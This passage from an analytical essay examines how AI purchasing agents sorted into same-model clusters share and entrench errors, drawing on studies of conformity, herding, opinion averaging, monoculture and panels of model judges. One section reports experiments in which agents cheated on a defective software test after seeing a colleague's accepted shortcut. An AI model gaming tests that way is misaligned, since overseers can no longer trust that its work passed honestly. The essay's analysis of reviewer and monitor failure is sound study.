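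For the furniture maker, an advantage of three to eight points would seldom save a plainly bad order, but it could decide a close one. Swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55% of the comparisons that Awuni and colleagues ran, so position was a bigger problem than family. Chae and colleagues also cite work attributing almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. A judge that can't tell good work from bad will sometimes wrongly pick its own even without a bias toward it, and the bad certificate still gets through.

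### What a discussion leaves out

A panel may do better than one reviewer because its members know different things. Suppose four agents are comparing suppliers A and B. All four know the same three points in A's favour, such as its low price. Each also knows one point in B's favour that the others don't, for instance that A's certificate names a different factory. Each agent leans towards A because it knows three points for A and only one for B, although together they know four for B and three for A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Human groups often choose the wrong option in such cases because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

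Anthropic gave problems like this to groups of four agents, with 400 trials per model. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with between 17% and 36% for groups running on other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Random guessing between the two options would have been right 50% of the time, so discussion among the other models mostly confirmed the misleading first impression.

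A second experiment tested whether agents notice a lying source. A listener had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, but the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

The listener had a chance of catching the liar only because the scouts' reports overlapped, so an honest scout would eventually contradict the false report. If four related agents all misread the certificate, their reports agree, and even an alert listener has no contradiction to notice. Making all agents more suspicious wouldn't solve this, and it would worsen the hidden-profile problem, where the group has to believe a lone member with unusual evidence.

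*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes two ways agents can reach a false consensus. Agents built alike may start with the same error, or agents may adopt it by conforming to the others. Sorting could make both more likely, because a cluster that starts with a shared error also supplies the majority that a doubtful member conforms to.

Conformity can correct mistakes, but it can spread them more easily. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* had models answer a question and then showed them simulated answers from other agents. The models gave up right answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) used nine models to simulate groups discussing 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Each agent's behaviour depended on the majority view and its own built-in leaning.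 Conformity could keep a group in a position that conflicted with the values its members showed individually.

The evidence on whether debate helps is mixed. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna) found that debate among copies of one model amplified errors, and that on hard tests the group often did worse than a single model correcting itself. But *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026), a study of more than 10,000 groups of agents, found that discussing mathematics questions made groups more accurate, because agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. On political statements, which have no correct answer, discussion often moved groups to the political right.

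These results may differ because only some groups include a member who starts with the right answer. An agent with a correct proof can show it to the others, who can check each step. In a cluster where every agent misreads certificates, no agent starts with the correct reading, so none can persuade the others of it.

### Debate in same-model and mixed groups

Adding reviewers may not help if they belong to the same model family. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Inverse-Wisdom Law*, ran 12,804 trials on three sets of tasks, including general research questions and software repair. In groups dominated by one model family, adding capable agents made wrong answers more stable instead of making right ones more likely. They call this a law, which seems premature because the pattern comes from three benchmarks.

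AlphaSignal's *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm's Wrong One* summarises a more direct comparison, an experiment on how models respond to a panel of agreeing reviewers. On one set of tasks, a Gemini model was right 64% of the time when all five reviewers were labelled as members of its own model family, and 87% of the time when they came from several families.

This 23-point gap may partly reflect the order in which the reviewers were listed, since reordering them within a prompt moved accuracy by 10 to 24 points and the mixed panel also had to be listed in some order. The reviewers were also scripted, so the experiment shows how a model reacts to an apparent consensus, but not whether a live Claude or GPT reviewer would have objected.

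### How group size changes the outcome

A group can also end up somewhere that its members, tested one at a time, showed no sign of going. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with a naming game:

1. Two agents, picked at random, each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice.
2. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't.
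3. Both see the result, and each remembers its last five meetings.
4. The program picks another pair, and the game continues until nearly everyone uses the same word.

All the agents in a group used the same model. To simulate very large groups, the researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word after every possible set of memories, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

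In groups of 24, interaction could magnify or reverse the agents' individual preferences, or create a preference where they had none. GPT-4o agents with no initial leaning between "White" and "African" mostly settled on "African". Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Larger groups were more predictable. The chance that GPT-4o agents would settle on "African" rose with the size of the group:

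| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance matches at the start can decide which word a small group settles on. In a large group, such accidents cancel out, and the outcome depends on how the model responds to its memories. If that response favours one word even slightly, the group will settle on that word every time, over thousands of meetings.

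If the same thing happened with certificates, a small cluster might reach the correct reading by chance, while a large one would always reach whichever reading its model's responses favoured. Testing one agent wouldn't reveal which reading that was. Clusters could also develop different habits without contact with each other. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" over "his", and groups of GPT and Llama agents did the opposite, although individual agents of all four models had almost the same preferences.

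Unlike these words, a certificate has one correct reading. The agents in the naming game earned points only for agreeing, and Flint and colleagues didn't test groups that mixed models. Their results are best read as describing what happens to a belief when agents gain from agreeing and nothing else tests it.

### When two clusters average their views

So far, each group has been cut off from the rest. Real clusters would have some contact with outsiders, and a simple model shows how much difference a little contact makes. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described people who repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and others' opinions:

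new view of agent *i* = sum over all agents *j* of (weight *i* gives to *j*) × (current view of *j*)

Each agent's weights add up to 1. Suppose there are two equally large clusters. Agents in the first are 90% confident that a parent company's certificate covers all its factories, and agents in the second are 10% confident. Every agent gives a total weight *s* to its own cluster, itself included, and 1 − *s* to the other. If the clusters' average views are *a* and *b*, then after one round

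new *a* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

new *b* = *s* × *b* + (1 − *s*) × *a*

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that each round multiplies the gap between the clusters by 2*s* − 1. With *s* = 0.9, the first round lowers the first cluster's confidence from 90% to 82% and raises the second's from 10% to 18%, so the gap shrinks from 80 points to 64. Suppose also that the purchasing agents stop relying on such certificates when their confidence falls to 60% or lower.

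| Weight on own cluster | Gap multiplied each round by | Rounds until the first cluster is at most 60% confident | Rounds until the gap is at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 7 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 69 | 138 |
| 1 | 1 | Never | Never |

In this model, an error lasts about ten times as long when agents raise the weight they give their own cluster from 90% to 99%. The last few ties to outsiders are therefore the most valuable. A furniture maker whose agents already deal mostly with similar agents would gain much more from keeping one outside contact than a well-mixed market would gain from adding one.

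Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson proved in 2012 that homophily slows agreement in much more general networks too. The delay depends on how ties divide between groups, and adding more ties in the same proportions makes little difference. They also showed that homophily doesn't slow the spread of something that passes on at first contact, such as a rumour. A false claim that agents copy at once could therefore reach another cluster quickly, while beliefs that agents revise gradually would take longer to converge across clusters.

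Clusters can come to agree without becoming accurate, because averaging their views adds no evidence about what the certificate covers. Two equal clusters both end up 50% confident, which moves the first closer to the truth and the second further from it.

AI agents also don't simply average each other's opinions. According to *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), the classical theory assumes that an agent uses all the information it gets from its network, but language models tend to follow the most confident voice even when a minority has better evidence. In DeGroot's model, an outsider with a small weight still moves the group a little each round, but an agent that follows the most confident voice might ignore that outsider completely.

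### Notes that outlast the conversation

Once an agent saves a mistaken conclusion to a shared record, later agents can pick it up without interacting with the agent that made the mistake. Each new agent that repeats the conclusion makes it look better supported. If five agents write that a supplier has a valid certificate, a sixth may count five independent confirmations even though all five read the same document.

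*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested something similar by giving agents true evidence that invited them to draw an unproven connection. When the agents all read the same feed, they accepted the resulting rumour more than half the time. Acceptance stayed above half when the agents took a majority vote, and also when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the rumour. The paper proposes that each summary record which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections an agent added. With such a record, the sixth agent would see that five confirmations rest on one certificate.

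Bad practice can spread through records too. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes 17 experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, in which agents had to pass a defective software test without cheating but were free to report the defect instead. In one experiment, 94% of agents broke the rule when their records showed that a colleague's shortcut had been accepted, compared with 4% when the records showed only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% over several rounds after one violation was planted.

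Warnings from agents that followed the rules limited how far shortcuts spread. Models differed widely in how easily a colleague's shortcut misled them. Claude Opus 5.5 spotted the defective test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut, while others were considerably more susceptible. If agents that spot the defect are also the most likely to warn others, sorting by lineage would leave the susceptible agents with fewer warnings. It would also leave the Opus agents with fewer bad examples to copy, so the harm would fall mainly on clusters of susceptible agents.

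An agent that disagrees may also leave before it writes anything down. In the Moltbook data, agents whose posts were less typical of a forum stayed active there for slightly less time, which is weak evidence for this.

### Ratings and the next partner

In the last step, the belief starts to affect whom agents deal with. Suppose a registry lets buyers' agents rate suppliers from 1 to 5. Agents from the purchasing agent's lineage give a 5 to a supplier with the misleading certificate, while agents from other lineages give it a 2. Both groups give a 4 to a supplier with a proper certificate.

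| Whose ratings the buyer sees | Misleading certificate | Proper certificate |
|---|---|---|
| A mixed market, with 60% from the buyer's lineage | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| The buyer's own cluster | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The properly certified supplier comes out slightly ahead in the mixed market, but the other supplier wins easily within the cluster. The buyer then orders from that second supplier, receives the order on time, and adds another rating of 5. The next agent in the cluster finds the supplier even better rated than before.

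A mixed market has a similar weakness if only customers can leave ratings. Agents that distrust the certificate won't buy from the supplier, so the 2s they would have given never appear and everyone sees an average of 5.0. The registry would also need to collect agents' reasons for rejecting a supplier.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of such feedback in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded each one. In the new version, agents saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

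For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 separate "worlds". In one, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing any recommendations. In each of the others, 720 agents took turns and saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. Half of these worlds listed the songs in random order, and half put the most recommended first. Because the worlds started the same, differences between them show how much depended on the first few choices.

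For every model, when the list put popular songs first, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents choosing alone did. The agents' recommendations also moved further from their independent choices than people's downloads did in Music Lab. By the researchers' measure, the average shift was about four times as large with sorted lists and nine times as large with unsorted ones.

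The human worlds tended to correct themselves. In 15 of 16, the link between a song's popularity and its independent appeal was stronger in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the agents, the link strengthened in some worlds and weakened in others, and the average change was near zero when the lists were sorted. The agent worlds might still have corrected themselves in a longer run.

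People listened to the original songs, while the agents read lyrics to different ones, so Hashemi and colleagues caution against attributing the whole difference to the agents. More capable models also herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with sorted lists. Language models don't follow the crowd in every setting. In repeats of classic investment experiments, they relied mainly on their private information and started fewer cascades than people did. But those experiments gave each agent a clear private signal, which an agent choosing among 48 titles doesn't have.

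The song experiment supports one part of the reputation loop by showing that agents' past ratings can steer later agents away from better options. But each world contained only one model, and the agents chose songs instead of partners. No experiment described here let agents of several lineages rate partners and then use those ratings to choose new ones. The complete loop, in which shared errors produce good ratings and good ratings hold the cluster together, is therefore an inference.

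### Feedback from outside the group

A strong objection to this argument is that agents can check a shared belief against outside evidence. Hinges break whether or not the agents agree about the certificate, and agents that can see them break have a reason to reconsider. An agent can also query the certifier's database, order a sample or compare prices, and none of these checks depends on another agent's lineage.

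Adding outside feedback to DeGroot's model shows how much it can do. Suppose the certificate claim is false, and in each round every agent averages the others' views and then moves a fraction *f* of the way towards the truth:

new view = (1 − *f*) × average of the views it listens to

The table shows how long the first cluster takes to fall from 90% confidence in the false claim to 10% or below. The isolated cluster gives weight only to its own views, while the mixed one gives half its weight to the other cluster's.

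| Move towards the truth each round | Isolated cluster | Mixed with the other cluster | Extra rounds caused by isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 10% | 21 | 16 | 5 |
| 1% | 219 | 161 | 58 |
| None | Never | Never | – |

In each row with feedback, isolation makes the error last about a third longer. That adds one round of bad orders when feedback is quick and 58 when it is slow. So the harm from sorting should be worst where the truth is slow or difficult to check. In the model, isolated and mixed agents get equally good feedback. A cluster that also gets its test results from its own members will do worse than the table shows.

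Agents do seem to correct themselves when checking is easy. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude, so the population was far from evenly mixed. But most experiments involved small language models, and a reviewer could test a result by running the code. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. This shows that agents can abandon a claim before an outsider objects, though the count doesn't include errors they missed.

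Feedback helps only if it measures the right thing and the agents act on it. A furniture maker that scores suppliers on on-time delivery would keep rewarding the uninspected factory until someone added a measure of how long the hinges last. In Vaid's experiments, the defective test likewise rewarded cheating, so an agent that trusted the result would have learned the wrong lesson. Even when a reviewing agent rejected almost every improper solution, 59 of 172 agents still broke the rules, Newsroom America reports.

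Some errors also produce no feedback. Agents that wrongly reject a good supplier never buy its hinges, so they never find out they were wrong, whereas if they wrongly approve a bad one, its hinges will eventually fail and customers will complain. A cluster could stay wrongly prejudiced against a small hinge maker indefinitely, even if buyers test every delivered part thoroughly, unless some agent occasionally orders from a supplier the others avoid.

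## Separate clusters compared with a mixed or uniform population

A cluster that persists in an error harms its own members, but agents elsewhere in the market may still have the right answer. The harm from sorting therefore depends on whether the alternative is a mixed population or a uniform one.

### Four lineages and one checker

Suppose four lineages each supply a quarter of the agents in the hinge market. Each lineage misjudges 10% of certificates, independently of the other lineages, and all its members misjudge the same ones. One agent judges each certificate and a second checks the verdict, so an error goes undetected only if both misjudge the certificate.

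A checker from the same lineage repeats every error, which leaves 10% of verdicts wrong. A checker from another lineage errs on the same certificate only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If agents pick their checkers at random from the whole market, a quarter of the checkers will share the first agent's lineage:

undetected error = ¼ × 10% + ¾ × 1% = 3.25%

Complete sorting therefore lets 10% of errors through, three times as many as random pairing and the same as a uniform population. A furniture maker placing one order would not benefit from the other three lineages, because it never deals with them.

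The advantage of having four lineages appears only across the whole market.

| Lineages that misjudge a certificate | Four independent lineages | Uniform population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 90% |
| One | 29.2% | – |
| Two | 4.9% | – |
| Three | 0.4% | – |
| All | 0.01% | 10% |

Both columns have the same average error rate of 10%. In the uniform market, one bad certificate in ten fools everybody, compared with one in 10,000 in the sorted market. If a bad supplier fools only one cluster, other furniture makers still have working hinges and somebody has grounds to object. But variety also gives a dishonest supplier more chances. In the sorted market, a bad certificate fools at least one lineage 34% of the time, and one cluster of customers may be enough for the supplier.

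### When the models are already alike

Real lineages make correlated errors, and Bugaud found an error correlation of about 0.5 between model families. By the formula used earlier, two lineages with that correlation would both misjudge 5.5% of certificates.

| Who checks | Correlation of 0 between lineages | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage | 10% | 10% | 10% |
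| Anyone, at random | 3.25% | 6.6% | 10% |
| Always another lineage | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |

Sorting replaces checkers from outside a cluster with checkers from inside it, so it can add no more errors than the outside checkers would have caught. Compared with random checking, sorting raises the error rate by 6.75 × (1 − *r*) percentage points, where *r* is the correlation between lineages. The increase is 6.75 points for independent lineages and about 3.4 points at a correlation of 0.5. If all the models were identical, sorting would add no errors, but only because the market would already have the worst error rate in the table.

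Similarity erodes the protection against market-wide failure much faster than it erodes the benefit of a cross-lineage check. The correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all four lineages fail together, but a simple case shows how large the effect can be. If the lineages judge half of all certificates identically and the other half independently, every pair has a correlation of 0.5 and all four fail on about 5% of certificates. That is about 500 times the rate for independent lineages, while the error rate with a cross-lineage check is only 5.5 times what it would be if they were independent.

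*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies this joint failure mathematically. If *k* models learn from independent data and each has probability *q* of getting a case wrong, the probability that they all get it wrong is *q*ᵏ, which gives the 0.01% above. Models that learn from the same data can all fail on a rare type of case that the data lacks.

Suppose one certificate in 1,000 covers a factory through a subcontractor. A random collection of 1,000 certificates has a 37% chance of containing none of these. If four developers train on the same collection and it has none, all four models may misread such certificates. If each developer gathers its own 1,000, the chance that all four collections lack them is 1.8%. A shared collection of 4,000 would have the same 1.8% chance of lacking them, so the reduction here comes from the amount of independent data. Cohen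 and colleagues point out that retraining on the same data with a different random start can help when a model errs because of chance in the training process instead.

### How separation can help a group learn

Philosophers of science have also found a case where separation helps, because groups that hear less from one another are slower to abandon a good idea. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Kevin Zollman, 2007) gives an example with four medical researchers. A new treatment is better than the old one, and the researchers put the probability of this at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who favour the new treatment try it, and both happen to get mildly disappointing results, each 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better.

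If all four hear both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. None of them now favours the new treatment, so nobody tries it again and they get no further evidence that could correct their estimates. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, she would still have put the probability at about 56% and run another trial. In this example, two misleading results in a row occur 16% of the time.

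Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, every researcher saw everyone's results, while in others the researchers formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results. The rings settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer. Among groups of six, those with more links between researchers found the better treatment less often.

This isn't an argument for clusters, because groups also did worse when a researcher's contacts were in contact with one another, as they are inside a cluster. Of the five most accurate six-member networks, four had few links, arranged so that removing any one would have split the group in two. A cluster of hinge buyers has many links inside and few outside, so one run of bad luck can still sway all its members at once.

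*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations under a wider range of conditions and found that the ring helped only on hard problems. In Zollman's version, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1%, full communication led to the better treatment in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. The ring led to it in every run, but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

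Silence probably doesn't help with most hinge buying, because there are many buyers and many deliveries, and a factory with poor quality control should fail noticeably more often than a good one. It is more likely to help with a specialised part that a handful of companies buy once a year. Even there, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies, such as having some researchers keep testing the unpopular option or requiring more data before anyone draws a conclusion. These preserve the competing ideas without hiding evidence.

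Zollman's researchers start with different opinions, so some of them try the new treatment. But copies of one AI model with the same instructions might all start with the same opinion, so a cluster of them might never try a new supplier. The variety would then have to come from other clusters.

Hedden and Raghavan modelled a case closer to sorted clusters. Buyers take turns choosing between two options, always picking the one with the better record so far. In one version every buyer sees all earlier results, and in the other buyers are split into groups and see only their own group's results, plus a small starting sample shared by everyone. An unlucky start can lead everyone to drop the better option when the record is shared, but some groups usually keep using it when records are separate. In simulations with 1,000 buyers, the combined results of all the groups identified the better option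 more often than the shared record did, and more groups meant fewer failures.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this benefit is decisive in practice. Large platforms already show some unproven options to learn about them, and a few customers with unusual tastes or an appetite for risk can provide the same information. Limited supply also forces buyers to experiment, because if the favourite hinge maker is fully booked, the next buyer has to try another.

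There is little direct evidence on whether language-model agents benefit from separation. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) had groups of 25 agents discuss contested topics over three kinds of network, one divided into blocks. The type of network affected how often discussions ended in each possible state but didn't determine the outcome. The topics had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether dividing agents into blocks would help them find one.

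### What has to connect the groups

In Hedden and Raghavan's model, separation succeeds when someone who can see every group's results could identify the better option. A buyer inside one group has less information than it would with a shared record. Zollman likewise recommends keeping the network connected when limiting communication. If the four lineages in the hinge market were never later connected, they would keep disagreeing about 34% of certificates without anyone knowing.

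The clusters would need to share evidence through that connection, since clusters that only average their opinions can agree and still be wrong. A useful record would give each supplier's name in a common format, how many hinges each cluster bought, how many failed and which document its agents relied on. A registry or a trade association could compare these records and investigate the suppliers the clusters disagree about. The agents would also have to act on the findings, and they might not, because some models trust outsiders less even when the outsiders are right.

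How often clusters share results also matters. Clusters that share every result immediately effectively have a single record again. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cites work by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, who found that occasional communication can work better than constant contact because people explore independently in between. The hinge buyers' clusters might therefore do better to compare results every quarter than after every delivery, unless a faulty hinge is dangerous.

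But different starting points can be useful even when everyone shares results. Hedden and Raghavan also simulated firms that repeatedly hire from the same 100 candidates and see how every hire performs. Firms that began with different information about the candidates hired better people overall than firms that all began with the same information. Firms that pooled their different information at the outset did better still. This result suggests that the ideal market has several independent sources of information that everyone can use, whereas each buyer in a sorted market lacks access to most of the sources.

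### When a better shared system lowers the total

Companies might not maintain several lineages even if the market as a whole would benefit. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that each of two firms can have good reason to adopt a more accurate shared system, although both would be better off if neither did. In their model, each firm hires one candidate, and the firms choose in random order. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately but gives the same list to every firm that uses it.

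The effect also arises when companies choose suppliers. Suppose two furniture makers each need hinges from one of three suppliers. Each supplier can take only one customer, and only one makes good hinges. A furniture maker's own ranking puts the good supplier first 50% of the time, and the shared system's ranking does so 60% of the time. Otherwise, either ranking is equally likely to put it second or third. The table gives a furniture maker's chance of getting good hinges.

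| | Other company ranks for itself | Other company uses the shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Company ranks for itself | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Company uses the shared system | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Each company has a better chance with the shared system, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40.0% chance, slightly less than the 40.6% it would have had if both had kept their own rankings.

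The company that chooses second bears the loss. If the shared list wrongly puts a bad maker first and the first company takes it, the second company, using the same list, picks the good maker half the time. With its own ranking, it would pick the good maker 62.5% of the time.

The harm occurs only when the shared system is moderately better. If it put the good maker first less than about 56% of the time, one company would do better to keep its own ranking, so the two would choose different rankings. Above 62.5%, both companies gain from sharing. The harm also depends on the good hinge maker having limited capacity. If it could supply everyone, each company would prefer the ranking that was right 60% of the time. The argument therefore applies better to factories with limited capacity than to software tools that can serve any number of agents.

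The losses from sharing appear modest in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. With two firms and three candidates, the loss was about 4% in one case. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some patterns of ranking error, sharing did no harm.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, the total value of the candidates they hire is at least half of what the best combination of sources would give. This holds for any number of firms and sources, but only if candidates never have negative value and each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The misread certificate could break the second condition, because a model that reliably prefers the parent company's uninspected factory to an inspected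 rival usually ranks that pair incorrectly. The guarantee weakens as such biases grow, and disappears if there is no limit on them.

### Clusters or one dominant model

Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that firms might cluster around different shared systems if several were available, giving up some accuracy to avoid making the same choices as their competitors. That would require agents or their owners to value being different. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues in which people diversified their choices when rewarded for it, but language models' choices stayed as similar as before, so owners would probably have to choose different models themselves.

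The choice of model may depend on which one gets better deals. In December 2025, for Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings in an office marketplace without consulting them during negotiations. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees later exchanged the goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals.

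Opus got better deals than Haiku. In the mixed runs, its users completed about two more deals each than Haiku's. Across all runs, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer for the same item, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling agents to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

The employees didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of the run with Haiku.

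These findings suggest opposite outcomes. If stronger agents win, companies have a reason to switch to the strongest, and the market moves towards one dominant model. But owners who can't tell that they are losing have no reason to switch, so several models could survive side by side. Businesses that buy in bulk would probably converge first, because they can more easily tell when they are losing. A furniture maker can compare the price of 10,000 hinges with last year's, but a person selling an old bicycle may never find out that they got a bad deal.

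Part of the advantage of using Opus would disappear as more companies adopted it. If an Opus buyer saves $2.45 by facing a seller with a weaker model, that seller loses the same amount, and neither side has an advantage once both use Opus. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, companies could each have a good reason to adopt the same system and gain much less than they expected. They might still gain something, since Opus also completed more deals.

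Project Deal was a small pilot among volunteers at one company, and both models were Claude. It shows that capability can matter among models from the same developer, but not that one developer's agents would beat another's. The stronger model also does not always win. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-4o mini earned an average of $3,349 per deal as the buyer, while the more capable GPT-5.2 earned $2,059 because it left more of the profit to the seller. A company that judged its purchasing agent only by price might choose the weaker model.

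Recent data suggest that model use is becoming less concentrated among a few developers. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examined ratings on LM Arena, where people compare models' answers, and traffic on OpenRouter, which gives access to many developers' models. On LM Arena, the rating gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. On OpenRouter, the effective number of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared market shares, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. For example, shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give 1/0.46, or about 2.2 developers.

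Some developers also kept distinct strengths. Anthropic's models, for instance, were consistently weaker in the English category than their overall rating would suggest. But different strengths don't guarantee different mistakes, and competition may leave rival models with the same remaining errors. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, and some of OpenRouter's traffic goes through software that picks the model automatically. Raman and colleagues therefore give good evidence against a single dominant model among OpenRouter's users, but not that those users' agents could usefully check one another.

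A market with many models can still concentrate on a few sellers. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), simulated agents traded more often than people had in the same experiment, but with far fewer sellers. The market's rules may affect how long such concentration lasts more than the models do. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, agreement among agents was extreme on the first day, and whether it lasted depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded.

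Attempts to protect people with weaker agents could also create clusters. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions proposals for credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar capability. Restricting trades this way in Project Deal would have kept Opus sellers from charging Haiku buyers more. But if the restriction also applied to reviewers, the weakest purchasing agents, which make the most errors, would get the weakest reviewers.

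## Mixing models as a safety measure

A furniture maker worried about shared mistakes could have models from several developers check every order. The protection depends on how much the models' errors overlap. A formula from survey statistics converts that overlap into an equivalent number of independent checkers.

### How many checkers a panel is worth

If the errors of *n* checkers have an average correlation of *r*, then

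effective number of independent checkers = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The formula follows from how much a panel's average error varies from case to case. If each checker's error has variance *v*, the average error of *m* independent checkers has variance *v*/*m*, and that of *n* correlated checkers has variance *v* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number.

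Bugaud found a correlation of about 0.5 between model families. Five models with that correlation are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.67 independent checkers.

| Checkers on the panel | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 | 1.42 |
| Limit | 5 | 2 | 1.43 |

The effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, so a panel with a correlation of 0.5 is never worth more than two independent checkers, however large it is. Two checkers with a correlation of 0.2 are worth as much as five with a correlation of 0.5.

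Measured panels come out near two. Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops, and *RoPoLL* (2026) had 13 models score chatbot answers. The largest panel, with 32 models, comes from Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*

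| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guneet Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *RoPoLL* | 13 | 0.49 or 0.71, depending on the data | 1.9 or 1.4 |
| Li, Yu and Li | 32 | Differs by task | 2.0 to 2.2 |

Question difficulty explains little of the overlap in errors in Guneet Kohli's panel. Nine independent judges with the same error rates should have reached a majority accuracy of about 94%, but the real panel reached 72%. Difficulty accounted for less than 14% of that gap. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so a question didn't count as hard just because models got it wrong. It could in the adjustments described earlier.

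Knowing which developer made each model did little to predict which models shared errors. Errors correlated at 0.44 on average within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs all combined models from different families, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges failed on the same items. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so a new family added much more than a new prompt did.

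The effective number also depends on what is being measured. Li and colleagues compared their panel of 32 judges with randomly chosen people. The panel was equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people for estimating how human opinion would split, and to between 4.2 and 6.5 people in the variety of its errors.

### What the number leaves out

The formula assumes that all checkers are about equally error-prone and all pairs are about equally correlated. It also describes variation in an average, while the furniture maker wants to know how often a bad certificate gets past the whole panel. That rate can differ greatly between two panels with the same effective number.

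Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of bad certificates, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Both panels below fit this description and have an effective number of 1.5.

| Share of bad certificates | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three miss | 1% | 5.5% |
| Exactly two miss | 13.5% | 0% |
| Exactly one misses | 0% | 13.5% |
| Nobody misses | 85.5% | 81% |

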